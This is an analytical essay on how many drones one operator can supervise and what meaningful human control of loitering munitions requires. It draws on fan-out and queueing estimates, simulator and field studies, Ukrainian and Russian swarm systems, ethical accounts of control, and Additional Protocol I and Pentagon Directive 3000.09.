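Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate effectively the "fan-out". In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the operator must spend on the robot each time it needs attention.

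fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can search by itself for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention. The estimated number of drones one operator can oversee is 120 ÷ 30 + 1 = 5. After dealing with the first drone, the operator has 120 seconds, which is just enough to give the other four 30 seconds each.

That schedule leaves the operator no idle time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. Each drone in the example takes up 20% of the operator's time, so the operator could supervise at most three and stay below 70%.

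The two times also change with circumstances. Olsen and Goodrich point out that users who distrust a robot check on it sooner, and that each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots grows, partly because the user has to remember what each one was doing. A designer can also lengthen neglect time by making the robot slower, without making it better at its job.

Cummings and Mitchell add the time a drone spends waiting for the operator, who may be busy with another drone or may not have noticed that this one needs help.

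fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If a 30-second wait precedes each 30-second interaction in the example, the estimate falls from five drones to three (120 ÷ 60 + 1). Even this figure is described as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many drones a person could control.

The formula gives a much lower number for the dive. An operator who wants to be able to call off an attack has to watch until impact, so the neglect time is zero and the fan-out is one.

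### When several drones need an answer at once

Fan-out works best when requests arrive at regular intervals, but drones searching the same road may all find the same convoy within seconds. Suppose six approval requests arrive together, each about a different vehicle, and the operator needs a minute for each. The second request waits one minute and the last waits five. In that time, someone walking at 5 km/h covers about 420 metres, and a car at 50 km/h more than 4 km.

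If the screen shows live video, the operator can see who is near the sixth vehicle when its turn comes, but they have missed the previous five minutes, when passengers may have got in. If the screen shows a saved picture from when the software made the request, the operator could approve an attack after the scene has changed.

The wait is longer if the operator also watches each dive. A dive from 2 km at the Switchblade 600's sprint speed takes 39 seconds, so each target takes 99 seconds and the sixth waits more than eight minutes. If the sixth drone were an original Switchblade 600 that had flown 60 km, its battery would run out at about the time the operator first looked at its target.

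Queues also form when requests arrive at random. If each request takes exactly a minute to answer, standard queueing theory gives the average wait in minutes as u ÷ (2 × (1 − u)), where u is the share of time the operator is busy.

| Requests per hour | Share of time busy | Average wait before the operator looks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 30 seconds |
| 42 | 70% | 70 seconds |
| 54 | 90% | 4 minutes 30 seconds |

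An operator who is busy 90% of the time handles less than twice as many requests as one who is busy half the time, but the average request waits nine times as long.

If drones need approval to attack, a queue of requests causes delay and some targets escape, but if they attack unless the operator vetoes it, a queue can lead to attacks that nobody has checked. One version of the software that Cummings and Mitchell tested gave people 30 seconds to veto. An operator who needed a minute per target would still be checking the first of the six when all of the drones became free to attack. The only safe response would be to veto every request without examining it.

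### What experiments have found

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared how many aircraft or missiles people had handled effectively in earlier simulator studies. The table gives some of the results.

| What the person supervised | Navigation | Mission decisions | Largest number handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drones, basic controls | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Small drones with an autopilot | Mostly software | Operator | 2 |
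| Combat drones that proposed targets and routes | Software, with approval | Software proposed, operator approved | 4 |
| Armed drones attacking air defences | Software, with approval | Software offered options or a single proposal | 5 |
| Munitions searching a wide area | Software | Software, with approval or a veto | 8 |
| Cruise missiles in flight | Software | Software proposed, operator approved | 12 |

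One operator could oversee at most four or five drones when they had to approve each proposed action and still give some attention to navigation. The limit reached 12 only in an experiment with simulated missiles that navigated entirely on their own. In it, 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles to urgent targets. Those with 16 did significantly worse on three measures of performance and were less aware of the situation.

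Most of the studies behind these numbers relied on expert observers to judge whether performance was acceptable. The numbers don't measure how often operators made mistakes, and a person can keep every drone busy while approving the wrong targets. In the study of combat drones that proposed targets, operators showed automation bias. They got used to accepting proposals that were usually right, and the drones destroyed more objects that were not targets.

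Findings also conflict on whether approval or a veto works better. One team found that people supervising up to four drones performed best, and were most aware of the situation, when they had to approve each action. Others found that a veto could improve performance on scheduling tasks. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues consider a veto dangerous in command and control because the situation is so uncertain.

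Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits. Their 12 participants, most of them officers or officer trainees, each supervised four simulated armed drones in two half-hour sessions. The drones flew planned routes to assigned targets, and the participants rerouted them when the situation changed. Each participant used one of four levels of automation.

On average, participants spent 82 seconds dealing with drones that needed help, while other drones waited in the queue for 35 seconds. Problems they had not noticed accounted for another 264 seconds. The simulation ran several times faster than real time, so these times do not translate directly to a real mission, but the proportions are still informative. Unnoticed problems made up 63% of the total time when there were few changes of plan and 72% when there were many. Typically, a participant who was not busy with anything else forgot to arm and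 fire over a target, or let a drone fly into a danger zone.

The estimated number of drones one person could control fell by 36% to 67% when the waits were included. The drop was smallest with the most automated version, which armed and fired the weapons unless the participant objected. Another version, meant to prevent overload, highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to reschedule attacks. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones, and the queues grew. Only three people tested each version, so the comparison between versions is weak.

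A far larger number comes from a field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021, part of a Pentagon research programme called OFFSET. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and ordered groups of air and ground robots to carry out tactics, such as surveying a building. Software could choose which robots to send. In an article from Oregon State University, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments.

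An algorithm estimated the two commanders' workload every five seconds, mostly from wearable sensors, and classified 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. But the algorithm took the visual part of the workload from a model built for a different task, so it could have missed strain from looking at too much at once. The commanders had also helped develop the system and used it every week.

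The OFFSET commanders did not have to identify anyone from video either. Printed tags represented hostile fighters, non-combatants and other objects, and the robots' software looked up what each tag meant. The exercise is good evidence that one trained person can direct about 100 robots around a mock town, but it provides little evidence about whether that person could judge 100 possible targets.

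A sudden increase in the number of drones can also cause mistakes. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 coloured drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour. Adding two or four drones from one clip to the next had no clear effect on accuracy. Accuracy fell when the number rose by eight and improved when it dropped by eight. The participants were members of the public recruited online, and the task was much simpler than a mission. However, an operator could face a similar increase if a colleague's drones were handed to them without warning.

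### Long watches and boredom

An operator can also miss things because too little is happening. During a long watch, people become less likely to respond to a signal, even though it is no harder to see than it was at the start. Psychologists call this the "vigilance decrement". It typically appears when someone is watching for a rare signal that is easy to overlook, such as a person stepping out of a tree line after an hour of empty road.

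A modest fall in detection can mean many more misses. In a hypothetical shift, an operator who notices 90% of people near a target at the start and 75% three hours later goes from missing 10% to missing 25%. A crew that still notices most people may therefore have become much less safe.

Automation can make the problem worse by leaving the operator with little to do between requests. Cummings and Mitchell note that people lose awareness through boredom and complacency as well as overwork. Overload probably caused many of their participants' long lapses, since the lapses grew when plans changed more often. The participants were inactive during those lapses, which can look like boredom.

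The direct evidence on drone crews is thin, and its half-hour sessions and seven-second clips are too short to show what happens late in a shift. Hunt and colleagues cite earlier work in which performance improved as a swarm grew, up to a point, and then declined as operators tired. They also cite a drone-control experiment in which people did better when their workload rose and fell than when it stayed constant. Both results suggest that supervising very few drones for hours could also be a mistake. The study of sleep-deprived sonar searchers doesn't settle this, because they were actively searching rather than waiting for something to happen.

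A Switchblade 600 flies for less than an hour, so an operator rarely has to watch a single flight for long. Lapses in attention are a greater risk for someone who supervises one drone after another through a night shift.

### Swarms in trials and combat

Technically, a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) criticizes the use of the word for any large attack, including mass launches of Russia's Shahed drones. The number of drones in the air therefore doesn't reliably indicate how many an operator is controlling.

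The best-documented combat system comes from Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes a typical group of three: a reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The operator sets the search zone and orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video. The bombers then automatically coordinate which attacks first, based on distance, battery and remaining munitions. One Ukrainian officer said his unit had used the system more than 100 times.

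Three people run this three-drone group: an operator, a planner and a navigator. It therefore saves less manpower than "one operator, three drones" suggests. To make the swarm harder to jam, the operator can transmit to it only once a minute. If that limit also applies to abort commands, a bomber could strike before one reached it.

The table compares recent systems with the OFFSET exercise. Only the OFFSET entry comes from a published study of the operator.

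| System | Drones per operator | What the operator approves | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFFSET exercise, 2021 | About 100 robots | Mission plan and group tactics | Measured in a field exercise |
| Swarmer | Usually 3 | Targets marked in video | Combat use described in the press |
| Swarmer, larger groups | 25 tested, 690 by design | Targets, according to the company | Company's tests and design |
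| Lasar's Group | 5 bombers | Not stated | Press report |
| Rostec's Supercam system | Up to 10 | Unclear | Manufacturer's claim |

Sputnik's *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* (2026), a Russian state media report, carried the claim by Rostec, a Russian state corporation, that one operator can control ten drones. According to the report, the first drone to detect a target sends the information to the others, which then strike together, and the software can set the order of attack without the operator. The report does not mention anyone approving the target. If the operator approves only the mission, controlling ten drones is much less demanding than checking ten targets, and the number of drones is a poor measure of human control.

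A person chooses the targets in Pasika, a drone system made by the Ukrainian company Sine Engineering. According to The Straits Times, the drones fly to an area and orbit there until ordered to strike targets that the operator has identified. A Ukrainian soldier said Pasika was highly effective against massed assaults that might have moved too fast for individually flown drones. He gave no figures for how many targets one operator approved or how often the choice was wrong.

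Ukrainian officials and manufacturers disagree about how far drone swarms have progressed. *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (blue News, 2026) reports that the head of the defence ministry's AI centre said in May that swarms were still being tested. Swarmer's chief executive, Alex Fink, said his company's technology had been used in combat since April 2024, with either pilots attacking manually or operators choosing targets for the drones. He said it could not yet be trusted to judge whether a target mattered. Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law called swarms "completely overrated". Both men have products to sell, but Fink's admission is more persuasive because it limits what he can claim for his own.

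### Ways to prevent overload

The simplest remedy is to limit how many drones can request a decision at once. Software could release requests one at a time, or a commander could launch the drones a minute apart. In the six-drone example, staggered launches would largely remove the queue, provided that the drones also found their targets a minute apart. Both methods give up simultaneous strikes, which are one of the main attractions of a swarm because they can overwhelm air defences. An infantry assault may also be over before the operator reaches the last drone's request. If software releases requests one at a time, a person or a formula must decide which target the operator sees first.

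A second remedy is to make every drone wait until the operator answers, as Pasika's reportedly do. If the operator misses a request, the drone loses a chance to strike instead of attacking unchecked. But the sixth drone in the queue must circle for six minutes before it can strike, which drains its battery and gives the enemy time to shoot at it. Swarmer's software cannot take evasive action under fire. Jamming may also cut the link before the answer arrives, in which case the rule protects people only if the drone flies home or crashes harmlessly.

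More reviewers can shorten the queue or catch more mistakes, depending on how they share the work. If two operators split the six requests evenly, the longest wait falls from five minutes to two. If both check every request, the longest wait stays at five minutes, but one may notice what the other missed. Getting both benefits would take four people in two pairs and enough radio capacity to send them all the video. That would use up most of the manpower the army hoped to save.

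Some designers propose software that takes over more of the work when it detects that the operator is overloaded. This could help with navigation or paperwork, but if the software took over approving targets, the human check would disappear when the most attacks were under way. Longo (2026) warns in *Crisis Governance at the Joints* that operators of such systems may keep formal responsibility while losing the practical ability to interrupt.

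An army could also base the number of drones per operator on the longest acceptable wait. If no request should wait more than a minute and each takes a minute to check, one operator can handle two drones that might find separate targets at the same moment. If the operator also has to watch a 39-second dive before looking at the next target, the second request would wait 99 seconds, so two drones would be too many.

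## When is an operator's control meaningful?

Even if an army limits how many drones each operator supervises, so that every target gets a full minute of attention, the operator may be looking at a blurred picture, accepting the software's label without checking it, or watching a dive that nobody can stop. People who want to rule out approvals that are only a formality often call for "meaningful human control", a phrase in use since 2013 that has no agreed definition.

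### What Article 36 wanted

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. By 2014 the idea had become central to UN talks on autonomous weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). The group wanted people to control each attack, not just the decision to build a weapon or send it to war.

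In a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them isn't really in control. The second premise explains the word "meaningful", because an operator who approves every box the software draws is in the loop but doesn't change which strikes happen.

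Roff and Moyes also treat control as a matter of degree. In a passage that Bode and Watts quote, they argue that a commander can predict less about a weapon that is less reliable, is used in a more complex environment, covers a wider area or operates for longer.

### A decision, a capacity or a process?

In a 2015 paper for CNAS, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre argued that meaningful control requires a person to make a conscious decision about each particular use of a weapon, knowing enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to judge whether the attack is lawful. The person must also be properly trained, and the weapon must be designed and tested so that people can control it effectively. Horowitz and Scharre started from existing weapons. Soldiers have long fired shells at places they cannot see and missiles they cannot call back, so a standard that required a perfect view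 and the ability to call off the attack until impact would rule out much of what armies already use.

This account fits the case of a Switchblade operator who identifies a tank, checks the road around it and taps the screen. It is less clear about how long the decision remains valid if the scene changes afterwards.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) located control in the whole system of people and machines, and set two conditions for it to be meaningful. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. If a child's presence is a reason not to attack, the strike should stop when a child appears. The second, "tracing", requires that the system's acts be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

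They built on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. As Liu and Xu explain it, people are responsible for an act if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that they own. By this standard, a driver who would brake for a pedestrian controls the car even when no pedestrian appears.

Neither condition requires someone to hold the controls throughout. Software that reliably broke off an attack whenever a civilian appeared could satisfy much of the tracking condition with no operator watching. If an operator approved targets without looking, the drone could fail that condition even with a perfect video link. The tracing condition can fail separately, for example if nobody told the operator that the tracker sometimes jumps from one car to another. The operator would then not understand the weapon well enough to answer for that error, though the weapon's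 designer or the commander might.

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, argued in 2019 that the debate paid too little attention to how armed forces actually plan attacks. In a large air operation, analysts study the target, lawyers advise on it, specialists choose the bomb and estimate the harm to civilians, and a commander approves the attack. The pilot may then drop the bomb through cloud without seeing the target. The pilot alone controls very little, but people have made deliberate decisions at every stage.

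This describes planned air strikes well but small drone crews less well. In a small crew, one or two soldiers find their own target and do most of these jobs themselves within minutes. If the final check is weak, there may be few earlier ones to make up for it. Dividing the work can also mean that nobody has all the relevant information, as happened before the Uruzgan strike in 2010.

### The evidence from 24 loitering munitions

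Bode and Watts studied the control that armies and manufacturers have settled for in practice. They catalogued 24 loitering munitions from ten countries, including eight Israeli and four American models, and recorded what each weapon could do by itself and what its operator was supposed to do. Their sources were manufacturers' brochures, government announcements, news reports, earlier catalogues and social media. They added case studies of the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

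Most manufacturers advertised a human in the loop, which can in principle give the operator a lot of control. The operator of the Israeli Harop, for example, can choose where it loiters, redirect it in flight, inspect the target on video before approving the attack, and call the attack off.

Bode and Watts doubt that such features are enough. A crew can launch a loitering munition without knowing exactly when, where or what it will strike. Models for use against people and armoured vehicles can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and reach 5 to 50 km. The scene may change before the attack, and the operator, often a soldier near the front, has to use the sensors to judge it while under stress. If software proposes the target, the operator may trust it too readily. Bode and Watts argue that this potentially makes control "more nominal than meaningful", even though a person still approves the strike.

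The targets have changed too. The Harpy targeted radars, which are usually military. In a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Bode and Watts report that 14 of the 24 munitions can target people and that manufacturers advertise 18 for use in populated areas. Telling a soldier from a civilian, or noticing that a soldier is wounded, takes more judgement than matching a radar signal.

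### How far the argument holds

The argument about targets is convincing, but the one about area depends on whether a person chooses the target after launch. If the weapon selects the target itself, anything in its search area that matches its target list is at risk, so a larger area means less control. If it circles until an operator has examined a vehicle and approved the attack, much of the uncertainty at launch is gone by the time the operator decides. The long range then matters mainly because it weakens the radio link and leaves less battery for looking.

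It is also unclear which earlier weapons should be the baseline for a claimed decline in operators' control. A mortar crew often cannot see where its shell will land and cannot call it back, so a soldier who swaps a mortar for a Switchblade gains a view of the target and the ability to abort the strike. Bode and Watts acknowledge that supporters of these weapons could make this comparison. The Harop also gave operators more control than the original Harpy because it added a camera for inspecting the target. Operators of newer munitions may therefore have more control than their predecessors, but they need it for much harder decisions about people in towns.

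Bode and Watts acknowledge limits in their data. Little public information exists on some weapons, including two Taiwanese models. Companies and governments also mean different things by "autonomous", and a manufacturer may exaggerate a weapon's autonomy to buyers but play it down to the United Nations. Most importantly, the sources do not show the rules under which armies use these weapons, so armies may never use an advertised feature in combat.

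In 2021 a UN panel appeared to describe the Turkish Kargu-2 drone as an autonomous weapon that forces affiliated with Libya's government had used against militias the year before. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully performs the drone's missions. But Bode and Watts point out that STM had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Neither of STM's statements establishes which mode was used in Libya.

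The catalogue is therefore good evidence that many munitions have features that could weaken an operator's control. It cannot show how often operators approve targets without checking them, because it contains no observations of operators at work. Bode and Watts wrote the study in collaboration with Article 36 and recommend a binding treaty. This is no reason to dismiss the catalogue, but data on operators' decisions would be more persuasive.

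### Standards that nobody chose

Bode (2025) argues in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that low standards of control can spread without anyone deciding to adopt them. Governments agree in general terms that people should control the use of force. In her view, decades of designing and using automated weapons have determined what this means in practice and created an unwritten norm that treats reduced control as appropriate.

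She finds the same pattern in air-defence systems, loitering munitions and software that helps commanders choose targets. In air defence, automation turned operators into supervisors who have little to do until they must act within seconds, often without understanding how the system reached its conclusion.

What people do is uncertain evidence of what they consider acceptable, because they also do things they consider wrong or acceptable only in an emergency. Ukrainian officials still insist on a human decision to strike, even though a former defence minister says Ukraine has tested weapons that do not need one. But a poor practice can gradually become a standard. If every unit approves targets in ten seconds, an officer who demands a minute may seem obstructive.

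Bode recommends that governments and armies specify what the person in control is meant to achieve. This could be keeping someone accountable, correcting the machine, acting as a fail-safe, slowing decisions down or protecting human dignity, among other purposes. These purposes require different arrangements. An operator who is there to correct software needs a clear picture and time to study it, while an army that only wants someone to hold accountable could just record the name of the person responsible.

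### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a human operator takes the blame for an automated system that he or she could barely control. The operator shields the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In a 2019 paper, she discussed the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, much of the blame fell on operators or pilots who had struggled with confusing automation.

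A drone operator could end up in the same position. Suppose the operator marks an army truck, loses the link and later learns that the tracker switched to a bus. The flight log would record that the operator ordered the attack, but probably not that the manufacturer knew of the tracker's weakness or that a commander chose to send drones into heavy jamming.

The Kabul inquiry, which blamed a breakdown in the process, suggests the opposite danger, that nobody answers for the deaths because so many people shared the decision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition addresses both dangers. It would not hold operators responsible for a weapon they had no chance to understand, but somebody must understand it and accept responsibility.

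### Is the term too vague?

Liu and Xu report that the United States has criticised the phrase "meaningful human control" as subjective and ambiguous. The complaint is fair insofar as governments can all endorse the phrase while disagreeing about every actual weapon. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's group of experts has since moved to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That wording is hardly more exact, and neither is the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

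Supporters can reply that people often apply open-ended standards. Doctors, for example, must take reasonable care, though nobody can list in advance everything this involves. Such standards work if people agree on some clear cases and on what to check in the others.

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace the term "meaningful human control", but they list four elements that its definitions tend to share, drawing on work by Ekelhof and by Eklund. Operators need training and clear information. They also need a way to intervene and enough time to use it. The weapon has to behave predictably and reliably. An effective system of accountability has to cover the weapon's whole life, from design to disposal.

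### Would a machine choose better?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they don't panic, take revenge or shoot first to save themselves. If he is right, insisting on a human decision could lead to more civilian deaths. The misidentifications in Afghanistan and the attacks on civilians in Kherson are some evidence for this objection.

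But recognising an object is only part of the decision, and software that does it well may still miss a driver's surrender.

An operator who is less accurate than the software can also make strikes safer, provided the two make different mistakes. Suppose that out of 1,000 civilian vehicles, the software would wrongly approve 20 and an operator working separately would wrongly approve 50. If an attack requires both to agree and their errors are independent, they would approve only one of the 1,000 on average. If the operator always follows the software, they would approve 20. Requiring agreement also lets more military targets escape. If the software and the operator each recognise 90% of military vehicles, they would jointly approve only 81%, again assuming independent errors.

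Some people believe that only a person should decide to kill another person, and they would object to a machine's decision even if it led to fewer deaths. Others support human control mainly to protect civilians. They would have to reconsider if realistic trials showed that software alone endangered fewer civilians than software with an operator.

### Should commanders carry the responsibility?

Hepworth and colleagues propose "meaningful human command" instead of control. In their view, control implies close supervision, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine, slows decisions and depends on a link that an enemy will try to jam. They base their proposal on mission command, in which military commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why but let them work out how. A commander would give the machine a goal, limits and a list of situations in which it must report back, and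 would remain responsible for the mission.

In one fictional example, a robot vehicle takes a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report any change of route that would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it later.

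That is sensible for an ambulance. But an attack drone that exceeded its limits after losing contact could hit something its commander had not cleared, and later approval would not undo the harm. A safer rule for strikes would give the machine less freedom when the link fails. A machine also cannot answer for its decisions as a human subordinate can. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not apply to machines.

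Their objection also relies on a narrow definition of control, in which an operator directly oversees the machine and can intervene. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions do not require this, and Ekelhof's account already includes the commander.

The proposal is still useful because commanders decide how many drones each operator handles, how large the search area is and whether to attack through heavy jamming. These choices often determine whether the operator can have any control. Holding commanders responsible for them would help keep operators out of the moral crumple zone. But a commander who cannot see the target still needs someone to check it, or good reason to believe the software can.

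### Four tests for a strike

The common elements of control and the evidence about operators suggest four tests for a particular strike:

- Information: someone knows enough about the target, the people nearby and the weapon's behaviour to judge the attack.
- Time: that person has long enough to use the information.
- Independent judgement: the person can disagree with the software or an earlier report, and act on the disagreement.
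- Power to stop: someone can break off the attack if the facts change.

The experiments on automation bias and Roff and Moyes's argument about the "fire" button support the need for independent judgement. Meaningful control also depends on the weapon's reliability and the army's system of accountability. Nobody can establish these during a strike, so the army has to test the weapon before using it and have a way to investigate afterwards.

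The table applies the tests to three attacks. In the first, the operator attacks a truck with a drone whose fibre-optic cable stays intact until impact. In the second, the operator marks the truck from 1,000 metres away and the radio link fails immediately, so the operator cannot veto the strike during the last 40 seconds or so before impact. In the third, people assign the drone an area and its software chooses the target, as reportedly happened at Zaporizhzhia.

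| Test | Link lasts until impact | Link fails after lock-on | Software chooses within an area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Pass if the picture shows the target and its surroundings clearly | Pass at lock-on if the picture is clear, but the information then goes out of date | Fail for the particular target; people know only the area and perhaps the type of object |
| Time | Pass if the operator can circle before attacking | Pass if the operator has enough time before lock-on | Fail for the particular target, though people may have hours to plan |
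| Independent judgement | Pass if the operator forms his or her own view of the target | Pass if the operator forms his or her own view before lock-on | Fail for the particular target; people judge only the area and settings |
| Power to stop | Pass until the last few seconds | Fail once the link is lost | Fail unless a supervisor has a working link |

An unbroken link makes it possible to pass all four tests but does not guarantee it. An operator who sees only a blurred shape lacks information, and one who taps whatever the software highlights is not judging independently.

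An operator can also pass every test for meaningful control and still commit a crime, as some of the Kherson crews did. Their control did not protect the victims, but it is a reason to hold the crews responsible.

### Where the accounts disagree

The cable-guided strike could be acceptable under all of these accounts if the operator looks carefully, but the accounts differ on the drone that loses its link. Horowitz and Scharre could accept that strike because the operator made an informed decision about a particular attack. It seems harder to accept under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, because once the link fails, neither the operator nor an ordinary tracker can respond to a child beside the truck. This is a loss of control even if no child appears. On Ekelhof's account, the judgment would also depend on earlier work, such as surveillance showing that the road was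 usually empty at that hour.

They disagree in a different way about letting software choose targets within an area. Bode and Watts want people to keep assessing specific targets directly and in real time, so they would reject it. Horowitz and Scharre's account might allow it if people knew enough about the area to judge the attack in advance, for example at an isolated fuel depot with no civilians. Supporters of meaningful human command could accept it within clear limits.

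A drone that chose its own target but reliably broke off its attack near civilians could even satisfy the tracking condition better than one that blindly followed an operator's mark, though this remains hypothetical.

Much of the disagreement is about how long control has to last. Losing the link need not matter if a sound decision before the attack is enough. But if someone or something must be able to respond until impact, every strike that continues after the link fails does not meet the standard, and neither does most artillery fire. Few supporters of meaningful human control want to ban artillery, so those who take the stricter view have to explain why drones should meet a higher standard. One possible answer is that drone crews, unlike artillery crews firing ordinary shells, can often keep the ability to call off a strike by using a cable-guided drone or waiting for a better link, so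 they need a reason to give it up.

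## What do law and policy require of the operator and the commander?

The law of armed conflict gives duties to the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. These duties are the same whether the weapon is a rifle or a drone with target lock, and the law does not mention "meaningful human control". The most important duties for a video-guided strike are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Ukraine, Russia, China and the United Kingdom have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts the basic duties as binding.

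### Before the attack

Under the principle of distinction, soldiers may attack enemy fighters and military objects but not civilians or their property. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat them as one. An operator who sees a man carrying something long therefore may not assume it is a rifle. Armies disagree about how sure the operator has to be. The United Kingdom applies the rule only to substantial doubt that remains after the attacker has assessed the available information.

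Proportionality limits attacks on lawful targets. An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The treaty gives no ratio of civilians to soldiers. Lawyers judge the decision by the information reasonably available at the time, so a strike that kills a civilian does not necessarily break the rule.

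Article 57 adds a duty to take precautions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including the military ones. Circling a truck again to check whether it is a military target is usually feasible if the drone has battery left and no friendly troops are in danger, but it may not be if the truck is about to fire on a patrol. In a small drone crew the operator often decides on the attack, so this duty can fall on a junior soldier as well as on a general.

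### The duty to call off an attack

Article 57 also contains a legal counterpart to the wave-off. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Article 41 protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to defend themselves.

The protocol specifies who must verify a target but not who must cancel an attack. When the United Kingdom ratified it in 1998, it declared that the duty to cancel extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to stop the attack. A Switchblade operator with a working link has the practical possibility, but may lack the authority if orders reserve the decision for a commander who is not watching the video. In that case, nobody who can see a child beside the target is allowed to stop the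 strike.

It is less clear whether the operator must keep watching, since nothing can "become apparent" to someone who has looked away. But Article 57 also requires "constant care" to spare civilians, and the duty to cancel would mean little if operators could escape it by not watching the video. A crew that uses a Switchblade as a fire-and-forget weapon should therefore have a good reason, such as incoming fire.

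The operator does not always have to wave off when a civilian appears. If one passer-by approaches a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town, the expected harm may not be excessive. But if the drone can climb away and attack the same target two minutes later with little military disadvantage, the duty to minimise harm would normally require the operator to wave off. The Switchblade can attack again after a wave-off, which makes it harder to justify continuing the strike.

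### Is it lawful to use a drone that cannot be recalled?

Once the link fails, the operator can no longer cancel the attack. On one view this breaks no rule, because the law requires people to do only what they can, and armies have always used weapons they cannot recall. An artillery shell fired at a target 20 km away spends roughly a minute in the air, while a drone that locks on from 2,000 metres and immediately loses its link flies for about 80 seconds. Many anti-tank and anti-ship missiles also finish their flight without further control by the person who fired them. Few lawyers would argue that Article 57 bans such shells or missiles.

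On the opposing view, a crew may be at fault for its choice of weapon. Suppose a crew expects civilians on the road and has a radio-controlled drone and a fibre-optic one, either of which can reach the same truck. Choosing the radio-controlled drone could breach the duty to choose weapons that minimise harm. The breach would occur at the time of that choice, so the operator's later inability to cancel the strike would be no defence.

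The strength of this argument depends on which drones the crew has. Fibre is expensive and can break if the drone circles, and the protocol does not oblige an army to buy the safest equipment. But a commander who has both kinds of drone needs a reason to choose the one that may become impossible to recall.

The second view is more persuasive, but under it some attacks after link loss can still be lawful. An operator who expects jamming has to judge the danger to bystanders throughout the flight from lock-on to impact. A commander can make that judgement easier by ordering crews to lock on from closer range near villages, or by allowing long-range locks only against isolated targets.

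The comparison with artillery is weaker if the drone's tracker switches targets. Article 51 prohibits attacks with weapons that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. If a tracker nearly always stays on a lone tank in open country, using it there could be lawful, but using it in traffic, where it might switch to a bus, could be unlawful. The commander therefore needs to know how often the tracker switches, and in what conditions.

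### What American policy adds

The Pentagon's current public framework, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers design, testing and approval in more detail than the treaty. It requires both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the UN said in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level depends on where and how a force uses the weapon.

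The directive does not require a human in the loop for every weapon. CSIS said the same of the previous version, which did not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. "Human judgment" can include a commander's decision to send an autonomous weapon into a certain area for a certain time.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve formal development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

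The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from this review, along with some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks. A Switchblade 600 whose operator selects every target would not need the review. But the exemption does not cover a weapon that also has an autonomous mode. An AeroVironment executive has described "endgame targeting". If the Block 2 could do this by choosing its own target, it would need senior approval even if crews normally chose the targets.

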